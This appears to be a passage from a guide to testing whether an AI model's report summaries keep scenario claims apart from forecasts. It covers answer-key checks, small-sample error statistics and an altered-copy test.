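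Someone who hasn't read the report should read the summary and list everything the organization expects to happen. Any scenario claim on the list is probably a scenario-to-forecast error. If a forecast is missing, the summary either left it out or made it sound hypothetical. The person who wrote the key can then mark all 30 claims against the summary, and the team can ask the question pair about a few of them.

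A result with no errors from one report is weak evidence. Suppose 12 of the 20 scenario claims survive and all have the right scenario. Even if the claims were independent, a model with a true error rate of 22% would still get all 12 right about 5% of the time. A single error is more informative, because it shows that the assistant can lose a scenario label in the team's own documents.

The team can also make a copy of the report that presents Scenario B and its opening assumption as a forecast, then ask the assistant for a new summary. If the assistant describes the canal the same way for both versions over several runs, it is probably ignoring the label, even though the description will be right for one version. The team should delete the altered copy afterwards, since it contains a forecast that the organization never made.
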